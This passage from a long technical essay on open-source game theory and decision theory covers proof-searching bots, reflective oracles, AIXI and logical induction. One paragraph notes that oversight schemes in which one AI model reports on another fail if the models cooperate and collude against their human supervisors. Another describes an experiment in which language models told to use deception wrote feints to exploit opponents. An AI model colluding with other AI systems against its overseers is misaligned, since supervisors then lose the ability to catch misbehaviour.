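where the limit *f*(*k*) grows fast enough with *k*. Then above some threshold it can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k*. For DupocBot, *p*(*k*) is "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy" and *f*(*k*) is just *k*. The implication holds because a copy that finds such a proof cooperates.

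The proof fits within the limit because one argument of fixed length covers every value of *k*, and applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing out that number. A limit of a billion characters takes only ten digits to write, so as *k* grows, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof. The argument also has to verify proofs from inside the system, which makes them longer, so the theorem sets a minimum growth rate for *f*.

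Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits. Roughly, any two programs cooperate with each other if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, provided both limits are large and grow with the length of the opponent's code.

A search through every string in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second, though this works best when the designers know what kind of opponent to expect.

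They also suggest how the theorem could apply to human institutions. Suppose two organisations each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and each has inspected the other closely enough to confirm that it has this policy. They sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement can be correct even though it looks circular, because each organisation can see that the statement gives the other sufficient grounds to cooperate.

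### Programs that give the benefit of the doubt

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no such proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Two copies of CupodBot with a large limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that the copies defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The action a proof can trigger therefore matters more than the default action, which for CupodBot is to cooperate.

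The same effect makes DIMCID, a more cautious program, useless. DIMCID searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that it defects against every program when its limit is large. If DIMCID finds the proof, it defects, so the premise "DIMCID cooperates" is false and the proved implication is true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists whatever the opponent does. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent rejects an action because of a spurious proof about it.

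CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies the opponent's, does not have this weakness. When it finds such a proof, it cooperates, which makes the premise true, so the opponent also cooperates if the proof system is sound.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in one program gives the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions. This symmetry doesn't prove the conjecture, because the swap doesn't extend to the proof checker, where statements about one action might have shorter proofs than statements about the other.

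Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a proof system that treats the actions symmetrically. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

1. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
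2. So if one swaps the actions everywhere in both programs, every search succeeds or fails as before, and both programs take the opposite action.
3. Swapping the actions in DupocBot gives CupodBot, and vice versa. The swapped match is therefore the original match with the players' places exchanged, so each program takes the opposite action to the other.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

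The result holds for every limit *k*. With the payoffs used above, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. The proof applies to this particular system, so a system that encodes the actions unequally would need a separate argument.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Lean 4. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, while language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it, so a reader mainly needs to check that the definitions match the intended concepts.

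The project covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. It settles 69 of the pairs, and the other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. For example, CupodTrollBot defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot itself. It finds no such proof about DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot has to prove, in at most *k* symbols, that this search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols fails. That would require a comparably short proof that the system has no contradiction of about that length, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

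PrudentBot faces the same difficulty when its proofs are limited. The original version could use a stronger system to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The only equivalent for the limited version is a higher limit. If it uses the same limit for both tests, whether two copies cooperate or defect depends on the unsolved problem.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Real agents seldom have each other's full code. One company may query another's model without seeing inside it, or may know only which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The opponent's actual program determines this distribution but may not be identifiable from it.

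Some information about an opponent's program makes no difference. Suppose each player could replace any program they submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. Neither player can then reward the other for cooperating, because a defector can always imitate a cooperator. The program equilibria that don't involve random choice therefore lead to exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

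Duclaux and colleagues studied the cases in between using a library of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. A program's distribution gave more weight to programs similar to the real opponent. The experiments used two measures of similarity. The behavioural measure counts how often two programs act differently against members of the library. The syntactic measure counts how many edits would turn the structure of one program's code into the other's.

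Transparency *t* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Picking one of eight programs at random creates three bits of uncertainty, so a signal with *t* = 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average. Each program also had a caution level α. It cooperated if it assigned a probability of at least α to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

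The experiments varied *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each value, the researchers computed all the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists:

| Caution α | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
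| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal, where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

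The exact thresholds depend on this one small library and on the assumption that the unsolved problem about proof length turns out a particular way. If it turns out the other way, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but each caution level no longer has a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in transparency because cooperation is sometimes undesirable. Some methods for supervising AI systems rely on one model reporting another's misbehaviour. If the models cooperated with each other instead, they would be colluding against their human supervisors.

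### Running the opponent instead

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. If both programs do this, they simulate each other forever. One remedy is to run the opponent against something simpler. TitForTatBot, another member of the eight-program library, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. But a program can exploit TitForTatBot by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against TitForTatBot. OBot does this because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

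Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 remedy is a bot that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against the bot and copies the opponent's action. When two copies meet, they start a chain of nested simulations. Each step has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends after 1/ε steps on average. The last bot in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both bots always cooperate.

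A program that always defects gets 5 when the bot cooperates without looking and 1 the rest of the time:

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2. A program that randomises can do better, however. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the bot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the opponent's expected payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*²

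With ε = 1/2, an opponent that cooperates half the time averages 3.125. The slope of the formula at *q* = 1 is 1 − 3ε, so cooperating every time is the best reply only if ε is at most 1/3. This lower limit matters little in practice, since the designer can choose a small ε. With ε = 0.01, a defector gets 1.04, but two copies that meet run about 100 nested simulations.

Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. It also responds the same way to programs that behave alike, even if their code differs. But his bot supports only some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can, and it does not extend to most games with three or more players. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised it in 2025, in *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria*. If the programs share a source of random numbers, the new bots can support the full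 range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's theory. The paper also characterises the narrower range they support without a shared source, which is still much wider than the original bot's.

### Language models as players

People wrote all the programs described so far. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can understand such programs and write their own.

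The first test used 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Mistral Small, a weaker model, scored 40.2% when it answered directly and 79.7% when prompted to reason step by step. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involve chance. Stronger models existed by late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

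In the second test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin but loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. Each program played ten rounds, and then each model received the other's code and rewrote its own. Each run had ten of these cycles, and each pairing had ten runs.

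The researchers gave the models one of three goals: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where it helped. Models told to avoid deception wrote many defences against exploitation and did most of the direct imitation of opponents' code. Only models told to use deception wrote feints, and they tried to exploit opponents most often. They did not score much higher than their opponents.

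The experiment shows that language models can take part in program games. It is weaker evidence that reading code makes them cooperate, because the programs played repeated games, in which a program can reward or punish earlier moves without reading any code. FairBot and DupocBot, by contrast, cooperate in a game played once.

### Which equilibrium, and who chooses

Program games often have many equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Alice's and Bob's programs each check whether the other's code matches a particular text, and defect if it doesn't. If it matches, Alice's program cooperates and Bob's tosses a fair coin to choose its action. Two programs can refer to each other's full code, so each text can be the other player's actual program. Alice then averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and Bob averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. A player who submitted a different program would face defection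 and get at most 1, so this unequal outcome is an equilibrium, as are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which of them the players will reach.

When the eight programs could read each other's full code, the equilibria fell into three groups, in which both players cooperated always, 11/18 of the time or never. In the population simulations, all 1,000 random starting populations ended up cooperating fully. Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot lowered the figure to 97.5%. These results suggest that cooperation is likely when programs spread according to their payoffs, but they do not help two players who each submit a program once.

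It also leaves open what happens when players prefer different equilibria. *Robust Cooperation* notes that natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems, but it doesn't show how to resolve them. When three players must agree on how to divide a prize, it is less clear even what the right question is.

A second limitation is that these programs do not choose in the way the agents in earlier sections do. FairBot applies a fixed rule without comparing the payoffs of its two actions, so it would behave the same way if the payoffs changed. A player makes that comparison outside the model, when deciding which program to submit. Critch and colleagues doubt that the analysis should start from equilibrium, since designers who can't predict how two simple programs will play each other are unlikely to have chosen their programs optimally.

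The difference between choosing a program and choosing an action also matters for causal decision theory. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers that print their answers simultaneously. Neither printout can affect the other, so by a causal calculation each FairBot would do better to print "defect". He objects that no program can get 5 against FairBot, so the calculation compares cooperation with an unavailable outcome.

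As with dispositions in Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can agree with him about which program to submit, because the opponent reads the code before acting. They disagree only about what to do once the programs are running, and FairBot has no procedure for evaluating that question.

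## Agents that predict each other with probabilities: reflective oracles and self-prediction

FairBot follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't need to calculate which action would give it more utility against its opponent. An agent that chooses its action by calculating utilities must first predict what its opponent will do. If the opponent chooses in the same way, both agents' calculations may run forever.

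In matching pennies, the simplest example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each runs the other, they loop forever. Predicting each other in some other way doesn't help. If the first player is going to play heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. The first foresees that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that it plays tails leads to a similar contradiction.

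Binmore concluded that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game. A halting oracle does not help, because a program that has one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that have one. Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players choose probabilities instead of actions. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, object that game theorists must then list the players separately from the rest of the world, although a player is a physical object like a rock or a cloud. They wanted agents that treat an opponent as just another part of the environment.

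### An oracle that may answer at random

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" M may toss coins, and it may also call the same oracle. Let O(M, *p*) be the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If M is sure to halt with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above *p*, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below *p*, the answer is 0.
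- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

Separate calls are independent, even if they repeat the same query. A program can estimate another program's probabilities to any desired accuracy by making queries with different values of *p*.

The third rule blocks the liar paradox. Suppose M queries O(M, 1/2) and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *r* were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and *r* would be 1. If *r* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and *r* would be 0. That leaves *r* = 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

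A reflective oracle must give consistent answers about all programs at once, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. They start with guesses that assign a probability of "yes" to every question and a probability of outputting 1 to every program. For each guess, the oracle's rules and the programs' code determine which guesses may replace it. A guess that may replace itself is a reflective oracle, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one.

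The liar shows why the theorem needs the third rule. On a graph with *r* on the horizontal axis and the answer that the rules require on the vertical axis, the required answer is 1 until *r* reaches 1/2, and 0 after that. A consistent oracle corresponds to a point where the graph meets the diagonal, because there the required answer equals *r*. If the oracle could not randomise, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal. Randomising allows every answer between 0 and 1 at *r* = 1/2, which adds a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

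The proof gives no method for finding the answers, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a procedure that approaches them. At stage *k*, the procedure assigns each of the first *k* questions a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, then runs the relevant programs for *k* steps to check for violations of the rules. If every refinement of the current assignment fails this check, the procedure backtracks. Each answer eventually settles, but one can never be sure that it already has.

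Programs can't in general use a reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. If they could, a program could calculate the answer about itself from the oracle built by this procedure, and then do the opposite without randomness.

### Matching pennies, and why the agents play equilibria

To choose between actions 0 and 1, an agent needs a model of what each would lead to. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent uses a comparison program E that outputs 1 with probability

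(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent queries O(E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the five, with utility 0.5, and action 0 be taking the ten, with utility 1. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.25, the oracle returns 0, and the agent takes the ten. Spurious proofs can't mislead the agent, because the modeller has already supplied a function from actions to outcomes.

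In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second players play heads. The first player wins with probability *q* by playing heads and 1 − *q* by playing tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability *q*. The second player's comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *p*.

1. Suppose *q* is above 1/2. The oracle tells the first player to play heads every time, so *p* = 1. The second player's comparison program then never outputs 1, so the second player always plays tails and *q* = 0, which contradicts the assumption.
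2. Suppose *q* is below 1/2. Then *p* = 0, so the second player always plays heads and *q* = 1, which is another contradiction.
3. So *q* = 1/2. The second player is therefore getting random answers, which the rules allow only if 1 − *p* = 1/2. So *p* is 1/2 as well.

Each player wins half the time. They are unpredictable only because the oracle is.

The same reasoning covers any game with finitely many players and two actions each, and agents with more actions can compare them two at a time. In a Nash equilibrium, a player takes the better action if there is one and may randomise only between actions that are equally good. The oracle follows the same rules when it answers the agents' questions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on those questions. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium arises from some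 reflective oracle.

The choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Three sets of oracle answers are consistent: both drivers always keep left, both always keep right, or each picks a side at random. In the third case they average 0.5 instead of 1, but neither can do better by changing alone. The agents run the same code in all three cases, and only the oracle differs. The model does not explain how the oracle is chosen, so it leaves open the same bargaining problem as program games.

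### AIXI and the grain of truth

Agents usually have to learn about each other from experience, and Hutter's AIXI is the standard ideal model of learning. AIXI starts with a class of environments that includes every computable one and some that a program can only approximate. It gives each a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. After each observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The weighted average of these environments is also in the class, but no program can compute the best plan for acting in it. An environment that contains another AIXI is therefore outside the class and has no weight in AIXI's beliefs, so the usual guarantee that its predictions will become accurate does not apply.

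Game theorists had met a version of this problem earlier. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game will come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth". A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow.

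The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. Leike and colleagues describe a small class of policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that has it. Each policy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. The best reply to any beliefs about this class is also in the class, so two such players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class. Adding that reply to the class changes the other player's beliefs, so that player's best reply can become another policy outside the class, and so on.

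Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by using the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. Such a program can also compute the weighted average of these environments. It can compute an optimal policy for any of them by asking the oracle which action has the higher value. A program of this kind can therefore implement a Bayesian agent that is uncertain which of these environments it is in, so the class includes environments containing other agents like it. If the agents know the game and each other's policies, they play a Nash equilibrium in which every policy is optimal even after sequences of moves that never occur.

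In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor say that the 2016 paper did not state or prove its solution entirely correctly. They extend the oracle construction from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs with any finite set of outputs. They also raise the objection that the whole approach gives all the players the same oracle, which is hard to justify. If the two drivers used different oracles, one that makes everyone keep left and one that makes everyone keep right, each oracle would be consistent, but the drivers would choose opposite sides.

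### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents must also learn what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either agent could win every round if the other kept playing the same way. The first would need to always play heads, and the second would need to repeat tails, tails, heads.

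Neither agent switches, because each began with a dogmatic prior under which any departure from its routine will almost certainly bring a reward of 0 forever. The routine earns an average of 1/3, which is better, so the agent stays with it. The prior gives the truth some positive probability, but the agent never collects the evidence that would raise that probability.

Leike and colleagues (2016) address this problem with Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. This makes it try things that a Bayesian agent would avoid. They prove that if all the agents do this, then for any ε above zero, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1. The result is weaker than the one for known games because the agents do not learn how to respond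 to situations that never arise.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider environments that contain agents as capable as itself, but it still has beliefs only about what lies outside it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make the agent part of what it predicts. They had in mind current AI models, which predict their inputs and their own outputs as a single sequence.

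They define a *universe* as a probability distribution over complete histories of the agent's actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. A universe therefore describes the agent's behaviour as well as everything around it. The agent has a weight *w*(λ) for each universe λ in some class, and its prediction for a history *h* is the weighted average

ρ(*h*) = Σ *w*(λ) λ(*h*)

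It updates the weights after each of its own actions as well as after each percept. Its predictions have two parts:

- the self-model, ρ(action | history)
- the environment model, ρ(percept | history and action)

An *embedded best response* is a policy that earns the highest expected reward when the environment model supplies the percepts, and it doesn't use the self-model. A second type of agent plans only one step ahead and uses the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. Since it chose its past actions by improving on its predicted behaviour, it learns to expect further improvements.

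The environment model runs into Emmy's 0/0 problem if the agent is certain it won't take some action. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty": ρ must give every history positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

Other agents share some of these features. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own policy but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, developed at about the same time as Meulemans and colleagues' model, predicts actions and percepts together. But if it uses AIXI's usual class of hypotheses, its own behaviour falls outside that class, and it fails to learn some sequences. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the reflective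 universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor.

Their first main theorem is that if ρ contains a grain of truth about the real universe, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions of its actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. The real universe includes the agent, so a different prior may change the agent's behaviour, and with it the true probabilities.

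The second result identifies where the new behaviour comes from. Split each universe into a policy π for the agent and an environment ν. Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly the agent's beliefs tie the two together by

S = log [ *w*(π and ν) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν)) ]

If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent whose model excludes itself. Any difference in behaviour therefore requires a prior under which the agent's policy is evidence about its environment.

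One argument for a prior that links an agent's policy to its environment is that similar agents are common. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, or may arrive separately at the same solution to a problem. A prior that favours short programs creates this link automatically, because two unrelated 1,000-bit programs take about 2,000 bits to write, while two copies of one such program take little more than 1,000. The link can also improve prediction, because an agent can use its knowledge of itself to predict a similar agent in a situation neither has faced. On average over universes drawn from the prior, the linked beliefs predict at least as well as beliefs that treat the policy and environment as independent.

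### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma again

Suppose an embedded agent is 90% sure that its opponent is an exact copy, and otherwise expects the opponent to toss a fair coin. Suppose also that it has no idea yet what it will do itself. It then has these weights for the four possible universes:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Agent defects | 0.025 | 0.475 |

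To evaluate cooperating, the agent updates on having cooperated, which leaves only the first row. The probability that the opponent cooperates is then 0.475/0.5 = 0.95. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoffs are

- cooperate: 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85
- defect: 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2

so it cooperates. A causal agent with the same table updates its weights on percepts but not on its own actions. It gives the opponent a 0.5 chance of cooperating whichever action it is evaluating, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

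The two choices are linked only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and no universe in the table contains a causal link between them. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

In repeated games, they prove that these agents come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, provided the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. The concept builds on the "dependency equilibria" of Spohn, who had earlier objected to giving a deliberating agent probabilities for its own acts. Mutual cooperation between twins can be such an equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee it. In a single round, agents that believe the two choices are independent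 will defect, as ordinary Bayesian agents do.

### Causal and evidential versions compared

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* use causal decision theory. Each agent models its options by replacing its own action and leaving the other agents' programs unchanged. So in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an oracle agent defects against its twin, like any causal agent, and each receives a payoff of 1. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their rule for the oracle to a condition called self-ratification, which requires that an action still look best after the agent takes into account having chosen it. Only defection meets this condition in this game.

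Instead of reasoning causally, an oracle agent could fix the oracle's answer to the question it asks, first at 1 and then at 0, and run the whole world program each time. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that asks the same question, both actions change together, so the agent cooperates. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor asks that question. But if the predictor asks the oracle what the agent's program outputs, that answer is the same in both runs, so the agent takes both boxes. Adjusting the oracle's other answers to match is not always possible. For example, no reflective oracle can give the answer that a program that always outputs 1 is unlikely to output 1.

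Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version because it allows cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. The second reason concerns ease of implementation, so it does not help show that the choice is rational. They leave out functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

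The standard objections to evidential decision theory also apply to their agent. As they acknowledge, S measures any link between policy and environment, whether or not it comes from similar agents. In the case of the honest researcher who asks for $100 million, receiving the request and paying is good news about the scandal, so an embedded agent would pay. An agent that overestimates its similarity to an opponent may also cooperate with a defector and get nothing. It can learn from the opponent's moves in a repeated game, but not in a single round.

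The self-model creates another difficulty because, as the agent learns what it will do, actions it seldom takes become evidence of unusual universes. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it and its twin will both cooperate, but gives a weight of 0.001 to a fault that makes it alone defect and 0.000001 to both defecting by design. If it conditions on defecting, the fault is a thousand times as likely as the shared design, so it expects the twin to cooperate with probability 0.999. Defecting then looks worth about 5, compared with 3 for cooperating. Slepnev made the same objection to proof-searching agents with faulty hardware. The grain of uncertainty gives the agent a definite probability here, but the convergence theorem does not ensure that this probability is reliable for an action the agent hardly ever takes.

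## Agents that learn what their actions do

An agent that is certain it will not take an action cannot compute an expected utility for it, because conditioning on the action gives 0/0. If the agent is only nearly certain, the expected utility is defined, but it can be badly wrong and stay wrong. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and believes that the ten-dollar bill is a worthless fake. Each day it takes the five, receives what it expected and learns nothing about the ten, so even after a thousand days it has no reason to change its mind.

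### Trying the other action

The usual remedy in machine learning is ε-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability ε, however bad it looks. Suppose the agent initially estimates a payoff of 5 for taking the five and 0 for taking the ten. After each round, it moves its estimate for the action it took a quarter of the way towards the payoff it received. It normally takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability 0.05 it takes the other one.

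| Times it has taken the ten | Estimate for the ten | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | five |
| 1 | 2.5 | five |
| 2 | 4.38 | five |
| 3 | 5.78 | ten |

Three trials take 60 rounds on average. After that the agent usually takes the ten, and its estimate soon approaches 10.

The agent still takes the $5 in one round out of twenty, so it averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = $9.75 per round. It can reduce this loss by exploring less over time, but not too quickly. If ε is 1/*t* in round *t*, the expected number of exploratory rounds grows without limit, though it is only about 14 in the first million rounds. If ε is 1/*t*², the expected total is about 1.6, and the agent will probably stop exploring before it has learned anything. A wrong action may also do far more harm than losing $5, and an agent that can walk off a cliff will eventually do so if it never stops exploring.

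Demski and Garrabrant point out that exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could conclude that taking the ten is worth 10 when it is exploring and nothing when it isn't, and no experience would contradict this.

### What a trial does not reveal

Even an unpredictable trial shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only on the rare occasions when it explores, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may excuse it as a one-off, so stealing looks profitable. But if the agent steals regularly, the interviewer will see this in the code and hire someone else.

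Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a more practical example. A company tests a self-driving car by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving gets better results. Once the company sells thousands of careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars always give way, so they start cutting them off. Trips take longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

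An exploratory action can also be unrepresentative because of what caused it. If an agent takes the better action only when cosmic rays hit its circuits, it would learn the effects of having damaged circuits rather than the effects of the action itself.

### A market in mathematical sentences

An agent that knows its own code and the world's could instead work out what its actions would lead to. It often has to act before it finishes reasoning, so it needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that fact, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

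*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gets probabilities for mathematical sentences from an imaginary stock market. A share in each sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day *n* is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A slow process keeps proving theorems as trading goes on. The traders are strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day *n* is at most some fixed power of *n*. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

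Suppose the market forever prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for large *n*. A trader could buy one share for each digit. As far as anyone can tell, one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would earn about 5 cents per share on average, and its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must approach 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. It also learns its own current probabilities without running into the liar paradox.

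*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, states the main existence theorem: for any process that keeps proving theorems, some program computes prices that meet the criterion. The program is far too slow for practical use, and most of its good properties appear only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that it is not a decision-making algorithm.

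One can build a decision-maker on top of it. Let A be the agent's action and U its utility, both defined by known programs. The agent reads the prices of sentences about A and U and calculates

E(U | A = *a*) = Σᵤ *u* × P(U = *u* and A = *a*) / P(A = *a*)

for each action *a*, then takes the action with the highest result. Garrabrant tried this on a repeated five-and-ten problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) and found that nothing guarantees that the agent will learn to take the ten. A trader who knows that the ten is worth more can bet on it only conditionally, and the bet is off if the agent takes the five. If the agent always takes the five, every such bet is off. The trader makes no money, and the market can keep the wrong price without violating the criterion.

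Exploration repairs this too, because the conditional bets then sometimes pay out. Exploration does not remove Garrabrant's second obstacle, which is that the agent isn't updateless about computations. Dai's updateless agent has a fixed prior, while a logical inductor keeps revising its probabilities as it calculates, and nobody knows how to combine the two approaches.

### The troll bridge

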